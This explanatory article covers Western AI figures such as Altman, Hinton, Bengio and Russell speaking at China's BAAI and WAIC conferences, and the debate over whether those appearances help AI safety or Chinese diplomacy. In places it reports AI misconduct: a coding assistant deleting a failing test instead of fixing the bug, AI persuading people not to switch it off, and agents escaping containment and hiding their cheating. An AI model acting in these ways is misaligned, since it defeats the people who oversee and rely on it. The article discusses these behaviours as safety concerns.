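# Western AI leaders and researchers speaking at Chinese AI conferences

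## The two conferences and their foreign guests

Since the late 2010s, executives and scientists from Western AI companies and universities have spoken at two large conferences in China. One is the annual meeting of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese), a research institute, which now takes place in June. The other is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, which now takes place in July and is part trade fair, part diplomatic meeting. In the two best-known appearances, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety in a video address to the 2023 BAAI conference, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, travelled to WAIC in 2025. Observers disagree about whether such appearances do any good, and for whom. The answer depends partly on who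 runs the two events, who attends them, and what they gain from a foreign speaker.

### BAAI and its conference

BAAI started as a government project. China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the Beijing city government established the academy in November 2018, when they announced a local AI plan, according to *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), an article from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences backed it, as did companies including Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. Deng (2018), in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean*, reports that the science minister and the mayor of Beijing witnessed the founding, and puts the academy under the "direction and support" of the city and its Haidian district. The city also provided much of the early money. VentureBeat reported that it put in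 340 million yuan, about $53 million, in 2018 and 2019 alone.

BAAI, however, describes itself as a "private non-profit scientific research institution". It used the phrase in response to the US Commerce Department's decision in March 2025 to add it to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the department accused BAAI of acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. BAAI said it was shocked by the listing and that the decision had no factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The state-run Global Times also quoted the academy's description of itself in *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities*. The South China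 Morning Post rendered the same words as "non-governmental".

The label "non-profit" is uncontroversial, and Feng calls the academy both "non-profit" and "government-funded" in *US-China tech war*. "Private" may describe its legal form, but the word is misleading because a ministry and a city government set up the institute and the city paid for it. DigiChina found that the scholars BAAI funds may choose their own projects, as long as they avoid the topics on a list that the academy does not publish. An invitation from BAAI therefore comes from working scientists whose institute answers indirectly to the state.

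The Beijing Academy of AI's conference is much like scientific meetings elsewhere. The first, in 2019, drew 1,500 people, including more than 100 leading experts from China and abroad, according to an anonymous attendee's account in *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The programme mixed technical talks with sessions on ethics and governance. The 2025 meeting had a similar format, with a plenary session, thematic forums and special events on subjects from basic theory to industrial uses, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, gave keynotes. Foreign speakers often join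 by video, as Altman did.

The audience consists mainly of researchers, but a talk at BAAI can also reach people who decide how Chinese models get built. At the June 2024 conference, the head of BAAI joined a panel on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) with the chief executives of the Chinese model developers Moonshot, Zhipu, Baichuan and ModelBest (photograph in The Wire China, 2025). Moonshot is now among the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models. BAAI trained part of this generation of developers itself. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (Jiang, 2024) notes that several people who worked on BAAI's Wudao project, China's first large language model, went on to run start-ups.

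Officials also speak, usually at the opening. A vice minister of science and Yin Yong, then a vice mayor of Beijing, spoke in 2019, and Yin returned in 2025 as mayor. In 2023, the year of Altman's address, Wu Zhaohui, another vice minister of science, gave the keynote on the opening morning. *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, a translation published by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies Wu as the later head of China's delegation to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. According to the translation, he talked mostly about ChatGPT's effects on work and business, and closed with an appeal for international cooperation.

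### WAIC and its rise in rank

WAIC is far larger, and the state openly helps organise it. When it began in 2018, the organisers included the science ministry and the Shanghai city government, and more than 170,000 people attended, by DigiChina's count. The list of hosts has since grown to include, according to UNIDO (2024), the UN's industrial development agency, the ministries of foreign affairs, education, science and industry, the state planning commission, the Communist Party's cyberspace office, two national science bodies and the city. By 2024, "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" had also been added to the event's title.

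In 2026 the World AI Conference offered more than 140 forums to 1,400 guests, and over 1,100 companies were due to exhibit in more than 100,000 square metres of halls, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). The conference has an opening ceremony with political leaders, a main forum, plenary sessions and many smaller forums on subjects from robotics to law. Anyone can register for a ticket to the venues. Investors come to find companies, and cities and firms come to find each other. The Japan Times described the 2025 crowd as founders, officials and financiers. The event now also includes a peer-reviewed research conference. Fudan University's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2026 to be Held in Shanghai* (2026) lists Sutton as the research conference's international co-chair and gives an acceptance rate of around 20%.

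Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy who attended in 2026, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that the political leaders spoke in a building across the street from the crowded exhibition hall. Officials and academics there chose their words carefully, and companies would treat what they said as guidance. She heard more detailed arguments in the small forums, where speakers debated whether AI agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

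The rank of the opening speaker has risen. In 2018 Li Qiang, then the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, read aloud a letter from President Xi Jinping, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *President Xi Jingping sent a congratulatory letter*. A vice premier, Liu He, gave a keynote that year. Li, still the city's party secretary, spoke again in 2021. His successor, Chen Jining, and the mayor attended the 2023 ceremony, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023). No premier appears to have come before 2024, when Li, by then premier, opened the conference before about 1,000 people. He returned in 2025.

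Xi gave the keynote on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. The president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also spoke. Xi's speech coincided with the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. A scientist speaking at the 2026 opening was therefore taking part in a state occasion, whereas the 2018 opening was an industry event with a vice premier among the speakers.

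### How a foreigner appears

Either the conference organisers or an institution that runs one of the forums may invite a foreign guest to speak. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, hosts such forums. The significance of an appearance depends on its form.

Speaking by video is the easiest way to take part. It takes about an hour of the speaker's time and doesn't involve a visa, a dinner or a photograph with a party secretary. Speakers can still take questions over a live link, but not in a recording. A recording gives them full control of their words, which may appeal to a company's lawyers.

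Travel costs more and exposes the visitor to a second programme of private meetings. On 24 July 2025, two days before WAIC opened, Chen Jining received Hinton and other experts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) published the picture and reported that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city and hoped the experts would pool their knowledge through WAIC. Such a meeting gives the guest a few minutes with a member of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials. It also lets the city feature a Nobel laureate such as Hinton in its publicity before he speaks on stage.

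The choice of stage matters just as much. A speech at the WAIC opening gets national coverage, which suits someone who wants to be seen in China, but the government also condenses it in a readout, the short official summary published after a meeting. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports Xi's address at length, then covers the four foreign speakers in a single paragraph, in which all of them commend China's contributions and echo Xi's proposals. It doesn't distinguish Guterres's remarks from the Thai prime minister's. A side forum has a smaller audience and little coverage, but it is probably a better place to change a researcher's mind, because the people in the room know the subject and can argue back.

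### Elon Musk, 2019 to 2023

Before 2023 the most prominent Western guest was Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, whose appearances took most of these forms. On 29 August 2019 he spoke on stage in Shanghai for about an hour with Jack Ma, the co-founder of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Ma thought AI posed no threat to humanity, which Musk called "famous last words", according to an AFP news agency report carried by BSS (2019). Ma also believed computers could never surpass human intelligence, because people had made computers and no computer had ever made a person. The two also discussed Mars, jobs, education and death.

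A Western executive had thus warned of AI's dangers at WAIC four years before Altman spoke in Beijing. There is little evidence that anyone treated the debate as a policy event. The state broadcaster CGTN (2019) presented it as a contrast between two tycoons, and reported that Chinese media and internet users had named it the "clash between the two Mas", because Musk's Chinese name, Masike, starts with "Ma".

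In a recorded message for the conference's July 2020 opening, Musk said Tesla was "very close" to full autonomy and would have the basic functions that year, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tesla ‘very close’ to developing driverless cars, says Elon Musk* (2020). He spoke by video again in 2023 and predicted fully autonomous driving later that year. In the same speech, he said AI carried "some chance of a negative future", which people should do everything possible to prevent, as quoted in Jiemian News' *WAIC 2023* (2023).

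### Alignment, loss of control and *anquan*

Musk and Ma argued about danger in general. Later speakers use narrower terms, and these do not always survive translation.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test when its user wanted the bug fixed is misaligned in a small way, and every company that sells AI has a commercial reason to prevent that. Loss of control is a more serious risk, in which advanced AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Misalignment is one possible cause. A speaker can discuss alignment purely as an engineering problem without mentioning loss of control.

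Chinese has a direct equivalent for the second term, *shikong* (失控), but official documents more often use its positive counterpart, *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the same DigiChina forum as Sacks, notes that "control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A promise to keep AI controllable may therefore have nothing to do with machines that resist correction.

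The harder word is *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". In English, safety is roughly protection from accidents, and security is protection from enemies. In official Chinese use, *anquan* often also means public order and control of information. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned subject is more *anquan* in this sense, and so is a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Translators have to choose one English word or use both. DigiChina's 2020 article describes the work of BAAI's ethics centre as "safety or security principles". The Foreign Ministry's English readout of the 2026 conference has "secure and controllable" in one passage and "safe, secure and controllable" in another, quite possibly for the same Chinese phrase.

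When a visitor calls for cooperation on AI safety, the interpreter says *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. An official who is thinking of data leaks or social stability can sincerely agree, so applause is weak evidence that the two sides fear the same thing. A reference to systems that escape human control is harder to misread.

### The main appearances, 2023 to 2026

- **June 2023, BAAI:** Altman, by video, calls for US–China cooperation on AI safety.
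- **July 2023, WAIC:** Musk speaks by video; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, holds a dialogue with a Chinese chip founder, Yicai Global (2023) reports.
- **July 2024, WAIC:** Li Qiang opens the conference; China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) names no foreign AI scientist or executive among the guests.
- **June 2025, BAAI:** Bengio and Sutton give keynotes.
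- **July 2025, WAIC:** Hinton attends in person, one of 12 winners of major international prizes whom China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) counts among the guests.
- **July 2026, WAIC:** Xi gives the keynote; Sutton is international co-chair of the academic conference.

Supporters see these appearances as a way to make the case for AI safety to Chinese researchers and officials who would otherwise hear less of it. Sceptics say China gains most, because famous foreign guests lend standing to its technology and its plans for governing AI worldwide. Others regard the talks as ordinary science and business, and think both the hopes and the alarm are overdone.

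## The case for speaking: a way to reach Chinese researchers and officials

Speaking at these conferences could be worthwhile even if no speech changes a government's mind. Supporters hope that a student in the audience will decide to work on alignment, that a Chinese professor who already worries about AI will find it easier to say so, that experts in each country will learn that their counterparts are worried too, or that an official will agree to talk privately for an hour. The forum on safety and alignment at the 2023 BAAI conference is a good test of these hopes because it brought together famous scientists and working researchers from the labs.

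### The 2023 forum

Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the forum, which ran all day on Saturday 10 June. Altman opened it by video and Hinton closed it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reports that the speakers in between came from Anthropic, DeepMind, several universities and BAAI itself. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, discussed how an AI system's decisions could reflect everyone's interests and how countries might cooperate before an arms race over artificial general intelligence begins. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) reports that Russell also told the conference that AI could greatly improve life or destroy civilisation, and asked companies to rethink how they develop it and governments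 to regulate it.

The advance programme in LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023) listed Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. Olah is known for his work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what the individual parts of a neural network do. The planned subjects included the safety of Chinese language models, ways to make large models pursue the right goals, and the launch of a Chinese translation of a book on alignment. LongPort's English version called the event the "AI Security and Alignment" forum, an example of the confusion caused by *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part in the whole conference, some of them online, including researchers from Meta,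 DeepMind, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

Max Tegmark had spoken at the conference the day before. He is an MIT physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks.

### Recruiting for alignment research

Tegmark's talk was also about interpretability, and was close to a recruitment pitch. He contrasted the field with neuroscience, where researchers can record only a limited number of neurons at a time and must respect ethical limits on experiments. In an artificial network, researchers can inspect every neuron and every weight (the number that sets how strongly one neuron affects another), change them and watch what happens. Few people worked on interpretability, yet Tegmark thought it was advancing far faster than neuroscience. He said that with more people in the field, researchers might go beyond judging whether to trust a system and produce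 systems that come with a guarantee.

An open problem in a young field is attractive to a graduate student because a newcomer can still discover something. Altman asked Chinese researchers to contribute to alignment, and Hinton said that he was old and hoped the young researchers in the hall would work out how to keep control of superintelligent machines. If some of them succeed, people outside China will benefit as well, because Chinese groups publish much of their work in English.

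It is hard to tell how many students any of these speakers won over. A laboratory at Peking University had been releasing tools for safer training since May 2023, before the forum. One of them, Beaver, adds constraints on harmful behaviour to the usual method of training a model on human feedback. Two years later Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his staff had documented around 31 Chinese groups with a few safety papers each. Some of those researchers may have attended the forum in 2023, but ChatGPT probably drew more of them to the subject than any visitor did, because it made safety urgent for everyone.

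### Backing for Chinese scientists who already worry

Several senior figures in Chinese AI were already uneasy about its risks. Huang Tiejun, who directed BAAI, spoke at the 2023 forum about how hard it would be for humans to control something more intelligent than themselves. He argued that people know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. That May, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who advises the government, had signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Two weeks before Altman spoke, Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had warned about loss of control at a different forum in Beijing.

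A foreign speaker might give cover to Chinese scientists who came to worry about advanced AI on their own. They are raising doubts about a technology that the state badly wants, and those doubts look less eccentric when the co-author of the textbook shares them on the same stage. Tse says that the technology and policy worlds are closely connected in Chinese cities, whereas Silicon Valley and Washington have quite different cultures. A professor who gains standing among Chinese researchers may therefore gain some among officials too.

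Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is a suggestive case. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, in the main forum at WAIC, he warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop in ways that humans can't predict or control. He had not spoken publicly about such risks before, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Hinton and Bengio gave keynotes in the same forum, though Zheng may well have given the same warning without them.

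Chinese researchers who want to dismiss the worry can also find an eminent foreign speaker who agrees with them, even in the same programme. At the 2023 conference, Yann LeCun, then at Meta and as decorated as Hinton, said that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence and that future systems would be controllable because their designers could choose suitable goals for them.

### Letting each side see that the other is worried

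Tse's interviewer explains most clearly why it might help for Chinese and Western researchers to know each other's views. At a conference in Berkeley, he heard people, including technical staff from the leading American labs, assume that China would never slow down or didn't care about AI safety. He thinks these beliefs serve to justify fast development, military partnerships and controls on chip exports. A scientist who has argued about loss of control with colleagues in Beijing can report back that it is too simple to say China doesn't care about AI safety. Tse wrote an article for *Time* titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S."

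The same thing can happen in the opposite direction. A Chinese researcher may suspect that American talk of danger is a pretext for holding China back. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge appeared with Tegmark at Tsinghua two days before the 2023 forum. He told the audience that AI is not a zero-sum game and that people should slow the arms race, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). A listener would have found it hard to hear this as an American demand that only China slow down.

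A guest who hears only the opening ceremony could also easily overestimate how much China and the United States agree on AI safety. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology for the Asia Society and attended WAIC in 2026, heard a leading safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Triolo's colleague Alvin Wang Graylin, who also attended, got a different impression. His contacts close to the regulators described safety mainly as security and control of information, and he found that loss of control hardly featured in the labs' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Both accounts appear in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

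Tegmark's visit shows another temptation, which is to tell the hosts how much they matter. He told the 2023 conference that China's voice on AI regulation was "really, really important", and welcomed "Chinese wisdom and leadership" in connection with Xi's Global Security Initiative, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023). Such remarks are polite and perhaps useful, but they also gave a state-run newspaper quotations from which readers learned more about China's importance than about interpretability.

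### Getting into the room

A conference gives foreign scientists an ordinary reason to visit and officials an ordinary reason to receive them. On his 2025 visit, Hinton met a vice minister of science and Shanghai's party secretary. The official readouts mention safety in general terms and don't identify the dangers he and the officials discussed. Concordia AI infers that Hinton probably raised loss of control over AI, which dominated his public speeches that week.

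Experts can also meet privately during a conference. At the same WAIC, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and groups from Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. It ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not who said it. The rule suits company employees and government advisers who could not discuss an emergency plan with foreigners on a live stream.

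### The argument from shared interest

All of this assumes that the two countries have something to cooperate on. In Shanghai, Hinton made the usual argument that they do, which goes roughly as follows.

1. States use AI against each other, for example in cyberattacks and influence operations. One side's success is the other's loss, so neither will help the other there.
2. A system that nobody can stop or correct is different. It doesn't serve the government whose companies built it, so that government loses as well.
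3. Such a system might not stay in the country that built it, which makes a failure in one country dangerous to the other.
4. Each government therefore wants its rival to keep control of its own systems, and can gain by helping it to do so.

Bengio argued the second step to the UN Security Council in September 2026, when he called uncontrolled AI a threat "that none of its members would choose" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

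The argument is strongest for sharing safety methods. If an American lab finds a reliable way to stop a model from resisting correction, Americans are safer once Chinese labs use it, whether or not they trust those labs. The main difficulty is that some methods that make a model obedient also make it a better product, so a government may hesitate to share them.

Restraint is harder, because a country that holds back its most capable systems loses ground if its rival doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government scores the outcome at 10 if both sides hold back, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other side holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Two governments that both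 prefer mutual restraint can still end up racing because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

Suppose the government is confident that it can control whatever it builds, and so scores racing alone at 12. Racing is then worth 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which is more than 10*p* even if the rival is certain to hold back. No promise or inspection would help, because this government doesn't share the fear the argument depends on.

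There are signs of both problems. Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Several also said that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power, since labs that are short of it cut corners. As for confidence, Tse cites a survey, taken after ChatGPT came out, in which the Chinese public accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence but still wanted it developed, because they thought the risks were largely controllable. American companies are not much more reassuring. Bengio told the Security Council that they admit their products carry catastrophic risks but say they have to make them more powerful because they are in a race.

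At WAIC in 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested getting around distrust through "safety in parallel" rather than "safety by agreement" (Concordia AI, 2024). Experts in the two countries would compare good practice, and each country would adopt what it found useful without waiting for a deal between leaders. Graylin points to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules to prevent dangerous encounters while remaining enemies. A shared vocabulary for AI incidents, or tests that both sides recognise, would require similarly little trust.

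Neither idea helps with a government that is sure of its own control. Only evidence of danger can, and a scientist speaking at a conference can present it. In his 2025 talk, Zheng said that a country or company that rushes to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage but is likely to weaken human oversight. It is uncertain whether China's leaders accept this. In DigiChina's forum on the 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati noted that Xi had spoken of loss of control, but found it unclear whether the leadership worries about alignment in the way that foreign safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group was a little more hopeful, suggesting that safety may be one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are starting to overlap.

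States share an interest in keeping the best tools away from criminals and terrorists, even though they attack each other's computers, so the first step of the argument also needs correcting. Graylin expects proposals about cyber, biological and chemical threats from such people to get further in China than proposals about loss of control. Some of the scientists seem to have reached a similar view. In 2026 Yao, Bengio and Russell signed a declaration in London that asked states to recognise a common threat from the spread of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The declaration mentioned loss of control among the challenges further ahead.

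### What Russell and Bengio asked for in Shanghai

Russell attended WAIC in 2025 and sat on a panel with Yao. He made a modest request that developers give up what he called the "arms race mentality", in which everyone tries to be first to build superintelligent machines, and put more effort into safety and control. In an interview for Jin's *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First* (2025), he said that AI people can trust to act for their benefit in the long run is "the only technology that has value". He also warned that an investment bubble could burst and that AI might put large numbers of educated people out of work. At least in that interview, he proposed no treaty or inspections, so a company could agree with him without changing what it does.

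Bengio has made more specific proposals. At Concordia AI's forum in 2024 he asked for international cooperation, risk thresholds, early warning mechanisms and investment in AI that is safe by design. At the 2026 conference he proposed mandatory safety verification, standardised risk management and a fair distribution of the gains from AI, according to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026). Yicai Global's *WAIC Highlights Part Two* adds that he introduced the United Nations framework for AI governance.

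Mandatory verification is the most demanding of the three, because it would presumably require developers to show that their systems are safe rather than leave others to prove them dangerous. Standardised risk management would let regulators in different countries compare companies' precautions. Sharing the gains fairly is the easiest for Beijing to applaud, since Chinese leaders say much the same to developing countries. The organisers' one-sentence summary does not mention humans losing control. Two months later, in New York, Bengio described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. Either he or the organisers may have softened his message for Shanghai. He also spoke that week at Concordia AI's smaller forum, where the subjects included open weights (models that anyone can download) and self-improving AI systems, according to Concordia AI's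 *AI Safety in China*.

### Could they do it all behind closed doors?

One objection is that scientists can have these conversations without a stage, and already do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together in small meetings that end with a joint statement. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first near Oxford in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. A closed meeting allows more time and franker talk, without state television coverage.

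Supporters can reply that the public and private events reinforce each other. Russell and Yao had both appeared at the BAAI forum four months before the first dialogue, and Zhang had hosted Tegmark at Tsinghua that same week. Tegmark signed the first IDAIS statement, as did Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's chairman at the time of the forum. According to Tsinghua AIR, the signatories agreed that coordinated global action on safety research and governance was key to preventing unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI, and that governments should curb reckless competition. BAAI then became a partner in the second dialogue, in Beijing (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In 2025 the Shanghai dialogue finished the day before WAIC opened, so people could attend both in one trip.

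This sequence doesn't prove that the public forum led to the private meetings. Senior computer scientists have many ways to meet, and the dialogues near Oxford, in Venice and in London took place without a Chinese trade fair nearby. Closed meetings are better for frank discussion among people who already know each other, and their joint statements can even show the world that scientists on both sides are worried.

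Public talks can reach students, whereas IDAIS invites at most a few dozen eminent people who chose their fields long ago. The 2023 forum filled an auditorium and was shown online. A joint statement may show a doctoral student that famous people are worried, but a speaker can explain why interpretability is a good thesis subject and answer questions. Public talks are therefore easier to defend when the speaker presents a technical problem to researchers, as Tegmark did, than when the speaker repeats general principles at an opening ceremony.

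## The case that the host gains most

Sceptics argue that general remarks at an opening ceremony can be useful to the host government, even though they may do little for a doctoral student. A famous scientist makes a state event look important. The state picks the other speakers and publishes the account that most people will read. When the guest calls for international cooperation, Chinese officials and state media can present the call as support for China's proposals and as criticism of the United States. Companies under American sanctions look more ordinary when they appear on the same programme. The guest receives no promises from anyone in return.

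### Who makes the case

Few of the people who argue this way were writing about speeches in China, and American politicians have made the argument most loudly about Chinese experts visiting America. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a government committee on AI governance, to an event about existential risk on Capitol Hill, where Tegmark was also due to speak. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" while Beijing was shutting American companies out. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, thought it reasonable to ask about AI's harms but wrong to do so in partnership with the Chinese Communist Party. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* quotes them both. *How China Is Meddling in America's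 AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) reports that even the Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's approach "dangerous".

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, has said that the Chinese Communist Party "exploits our openness". He was talking about Chinese propaganda on American data centres, but the same worry applies to the Shanghai conference, arguably more strongly. Xue and Zeng were guests at an event that an American senator ran and American journalists could freely attack, whereas foreigners at WAIC speak at one that the Chinese government runs and its own media describe.

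Researchers who study Chinese media make a more careful case. In *How China Sees AI Safety*, Colville accepts that scientists on both sides should discuss catastrophic risks. But he warns against an "imagined convergence", in which Westerners hear Chinese companies and officials use familiar words about safety and assume that both sides have the same priorities. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from his organisation, the China Media Project, points to a commercial motive for using those words. When China's internet regulator published a safety framework in 2025, an accompanying expert opinion said it should help to "gain international trust" and prepare for Chinese AI to expand abroad. The report also argues that Western institutions have been so keen to find common ground on catastrophic risk that they have pushed political risks aside.

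Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) makes the related objection that official cooperation on AI must not ignore censorship, surveillance and repression for the sake of agreement on guardrails. The foundation adds that the lack of visible opposition to AI in China isn't evidence of public consent, because the state has silenced the lawyers, journalists and activists who might have objected. By that standard, a visitor who talks for an hour about superintelligence and never mentions surveillance has left out a danger of AI that people in China already live with.

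### A stage for Chinese proposals

Chinese officials are open about wanting WAIC to advance the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi proposed in 2023. In *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs Attends Press Conference* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, lists the conference among the ways China has carried out the initiative. *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He, 2025), an article from the party newspaper People's Daily, calls that year's conference a major step for the initiative.

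The party hopes to gain what it calls "discourse power", which means influence over what the world discusses and in what terms. As China Media Project notes, the AI scientist Gao Wen wrote in People's Daily in 2018 that whoever opened up new areas of AI would have more discourse power. Foreign speakers are useful here because outsiders tend to discount what a government says about itself.

In 2025 the timing of WAIC helped Beijing draw a contrast with Washington. On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which aimed to win an AI race and sell allies packages of American chips, models and standards. Three days later, Li Qiang opened WAIC with the proposal for WAICO, the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Hinton gave his keynote.

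Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese plan in full. Most of the plan's 13 points concern development, including data centres, clean energy, shared data, open-source software, AI in industry and public services, and training for poorer countries. The plan also gives the United Nations a central place. One point covers safety and calls for risk assessments, testing, shared information about threats, emergency response and more research on interpretability. The plan says that AI should be controllable, but it doesn't discuss how a system might escape human control or what to do if one did. It calls on "all parties" to act and sets no deadlines, so it doesn't bind China or anyone else.

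A year after the proposal, 29 countries signed the agreement to found WAICO on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Twelve of the signatories were Asian and ten were African, and the others included Russia, Serbia, Brazil and Cuba, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). No major Western democracy joined. WAICO is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports, although the 2025 plan had relied heavily on the UN and Guterres attended the signing.

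In his keynote the next day, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He didn't name the United States, but PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* links the phrase to American limits on technology exports. A foreign scientist who came that week to discuss how to test AI agents was therefore also a guest at the launch of a Chinese-led organisation and, in effect, at a protest against export controls.

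State television then looked for foreign approval. CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026) reports that WAICO received "widespread praise" from international guests, and quotes four of them, all speakers at a forum that Fudan University helped host. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who runs an AI centre in Kenya, was happy about the announcement. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, was excited that Xi had given a specific number of training places. But Golestan Sally Radwan of the UN Environment Programme only hoped for an invitation to take part and remarked that so far the organisation was mainly for governments. Armin Grunwald, who advises the German parliament on technology, saw a chance to return to "a more cooperative approach" but didn't mention WAICO in the words CGTN quoted.

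### What became of Hinton's words

Hinton's 2025 keynote allows a closer comparison, because Geopolitechs also published a full text of the talk. Much of it is a lecture in which he covered the history of AI, argued that language models understand words in much the way people do, and explained why identical copies of a digital system can pool what they learn far faster than people can. He then compared advanced AI to a tiger cub that its owner will not be able to control once it grows up, and doubted that people could switch such a system off, since it could persuade them not to.

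Hinton discussed international politics only at the end of his talk. He based his case for cooperation on shared interests, which left little hope of cooperation on cyberattacks, lethal weapons or disinformation. He proposed a network of national safety institutes that would each study how to make AI benevolent and share their findings. He did not mention the American or Chinese plans.

Eleven days later, China Daily printed *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (Dzodin, 2025), an opinion article about the conference by a senior fellow at a Chinese think tank. The article describes Hinton's tiger cub comparison and the difficulty of switching AI off accurately enough. Dzodin then compares the two governments' plans. He calls the American one an "irresponsible political diatribe against China", and says it is clear to him which plan Hinton thinks is urgently needed and which one Hinton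 considers an existential threat to humanity. He also suggests that this is why Hinton chose WAIC for his first trip to China. Nothing in the talk supports these claims about Hinton. The article leaves out Hinton's doubts about cooperation on weapons and cyberattacks, which fit badly with a plan for countries to work together on almost everything. The Information Office of Shanghai Municipality republished the article on its website.

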